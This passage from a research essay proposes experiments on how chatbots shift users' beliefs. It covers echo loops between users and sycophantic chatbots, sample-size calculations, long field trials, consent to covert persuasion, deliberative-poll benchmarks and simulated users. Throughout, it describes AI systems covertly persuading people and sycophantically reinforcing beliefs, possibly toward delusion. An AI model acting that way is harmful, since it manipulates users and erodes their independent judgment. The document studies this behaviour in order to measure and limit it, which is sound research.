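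Comparing the average belief in each group could miss the loop completely. In the earlier example of a strong echo, each exchange multiplied a person's extra confidence by 1.06. Suppose half the participants, the believers, start 10 points above their normal confidence, and the other half, the doubters, start 10 points below. After ten exchanges with the responsive chatbot, the believers are 17.9 points above normal and the doubters 17.9 below. In the replay group, a believer is as likely to receive a doubter's replies as another believer's, so the effects of the replies cancel out on average and the believers finish only 0.3 points above normal. The average difference from normal is zero in both groups, but the gap between believers and doubters grows from 20 points to 36 with the responsive chatbot and shrinks to less than 1 with the replay.

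Matching each person with someone who started with the same opinion would also hide the loop, because each person would read much the same replies as their own messages would have prompted.

A replay also doesn't answer people's questions, so they may stop listening. In a better version, the chatbot would answer everyone's actual messages, but the strength of its endorsement would depend on a confidence rating it received at each turn. In one group the rating would be the person's own, and in the other it would come from a randomly chosen stranger.

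It is practical to ask people to rate their belief at each turn. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue against people's views on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked for a new rating after each of its messages. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, about half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed them a lot early on, then partly changed them back. In a runaway loop, belief should instead keep growing in later exchanges. But GPT-5 was opposing these people, not echoing them, and most conversations lasted only four turns.

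Repeatedly asking people for their opinion may itself change what they believe, or encourage them to stick to an earlier answer, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could check for this by asking a random subset of participants only at the beginning and the end.

If believers and doubters moved apart no faster with their own ratings than with a stranger's, that would count against the interactive account in this setting. If they did move apart faster, researchers could test whether the loop is structured by estimating its strength from the first five exchanges and forecasting the average belief after 20. Accurate forecasts would support premise 4, and poor ones would count against it. For safety, the experiment would have to use minor beliefs, such as whether a business idea is promising, so it couldn't show whether the same loop produces delusions.

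### Months of ordinary use

The most realistic test would randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot that they use for months for their own purposes. Some versions would include more factual claims in their answers, and others would have a warmer tone. If influence is structured, the features with the largest effects in short experiments should also have the largest effects here. A different ranking of the features would count against premise 3, as would large changes of opinion that none of the listed features predicted.

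Small effects make such experiments expensive. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For an effect of *d* standard deviations, the number of people they need in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. For *d* = 0.034, the effect of secret persuasion in Kalla's eight-week experiment, the formula gives about 13,600 people per group. If Kalla's three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, so a simple comparison had roughly a one-in-eight chance of detecting that effect.

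Measuring attitudes beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If people's earlier and later attitudes have a correlation of 0.8, the required number falls to 36% of the original (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), or about 4,900 per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers need to recruit about 6,100 per group. Comparing two features takes more people still. Detecting a difference half as large, 0.017, would require four times as many people, or about 19,600 per group even with the earlier measurement.

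Recording which users encounter the persuasion could help more than recruiting extra people. If the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations came entirely from a tenth of users, who raised the subject and moved by 0.34, researchers who compared only those users would need about 136 of them per group. To find that many, they would need to recruit about 1,360 people per group, a tenth of the original number.

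A long experiment could also show whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that persuasion studies have not systematically varied the AI's accuracy, and that many participants are using the system for the first time. If people discounted a chatbot after catching its mistakes, the effect of each extra claim would change over the months. A list of features would then need to include the chatbot's record of accuracy with that user.

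#### Who can run these experiments

Independent researchers can run the prediction contest and the rewriting experiments using only a closed model's replies, but audits of activations need the company's cooperation. Field experiments are difficult for a similar reason. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that companies own much of the data on real chatbot use. The conversations that some users publish or donate are more realistic than laboratory ones, but they weren't designed to distinguish causation from correlation.

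Researchers can build their own chatbot, as Kalla did, though people may not use it the way they use their usual one. A company could instead randomly assign settings to its users and let outside researchers choose what to measure and publish the results. It would have to release any update to every group at the same time, or the effect of a new model could be mistaken for an effect of the settings.

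### Consent to covert influence

People can't fully consent to persuasion they don't know about, but telling them about it may change the result. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers showed randomly chosen participants a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. In one study, another group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. As the title indicates, such warnings offer some protection, so an experiment with full disclosure would probably underestimate how much a secret campaign could change people's views.

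The Reddit experiment gave users no chance to refuse. Moore and colleagues obtained consent, warned people about contentious subjects and let them stop at any time, but told them only afterwards that their partner was an AI. In a long field experiment, researchers could warn every group that the chatbot may try to change their minds, without naming the subject. The groups would remain comparable, although the effect might be smaller than it would be without the warning.

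Other precautions would limit the harm. Half of the participants could hear arguments for a policy and the other half arguments against it, so that the experiment doesn't push the public in one direction. Afterwards, researchers could reveal its aim and correct any false claims, which worked in the experiments on conspiracy theories.

People who are lonely or at risk of delusions are the hardest to study. Ethics committees would rightly object to exposing them to a more manipulative chatbot, but an experiment that excludes them leaves out the people who matter most to the dyadic view. Researchers could instead test a reduction in influence by giving half of these users a less sycophantic version of the chatbot they already use and seeing whether they do better than the rest.

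### A standard for legitimate influence

None of these experiments would show whether a change of mind was good or bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they receive balanced information, discuss policies in small groups and question experts with opposing views. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, Hewitt and colleagues treat that as initial evidence that the chatbot's influence is legitimate.

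Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models. Most discussed some of 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a quarter talked about travel instead. The average change in opinion on each proposal after the policy conversations was positively associated with the change in the polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the policy conversations with chatbots left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible reason but did not test this.

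The benchmark is useful as a warning, but it compares only people's final opinions. A chatbot that lied to people to move them in the same direction as a deliberative poll would pass. A chatbot could also fail for a good reason, such as giving people important facts that the poll's organisers left out. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference individually and don't suggest training models to match the polls. The polls also go out of date, and all the data come from the United States.

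The six models changed opinions by similar amounts, even though participants enjoyed some much more than others. If a prediction contest covered only neutral conversations like these, the average effect in past experiments would probably predict a new model's effect well, so predictions based on named features could do little better.

### Whether simulated users can replace people

Simulated users would avoid most of the expense and the ethical problems, but they don't yet respond to persuasion as people do. Moore and colleagues had a language model play the user and tested it with a persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. On average, this changed the simulated user's belief more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one example about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the belief at about 3 per cent, while the repeated sentence moved it to 92 per cent. The repeated sentence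 also outperformed four of the five advanced models tested. A developer who relied on this simulation would misjudge which models are persuasive.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated user that keeps a record of several related beliefs. For the statement about social media, one might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. The program splits each message into claims, adjusts the beliefs each claim relates to, and then writes a reply. With this version, the repeated sentence came last. GPT-5.4 scored how closely the conversations resembled a human's, giving this version 81 out of 100, real conversations 80, and the ordinary simulated user 65.

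Predicting what particular people would believe afterwards was harder. The average error was 0.143 for the new simulation, 0.145 for the ordinary one, and 0.151 for a forecast based on another person with similar starting beliefs. These differences are too small to show which method is best, and the test covered only one statement and 76 people. The forecast based on another person is also easier to beat than it sounds, because one person's answers include their own quirks, while a simulation can stay close to the average.

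For now, simulated users can help researchers decide which versions of a chatbot to test on people. Researchers could also include the new simulation in the prediction contest. It is built on the assumption that influence is structured, with each claim shifting a few specific beliefs, so accurate forecasts on new topics would be evidence that real persuasion works similarly.
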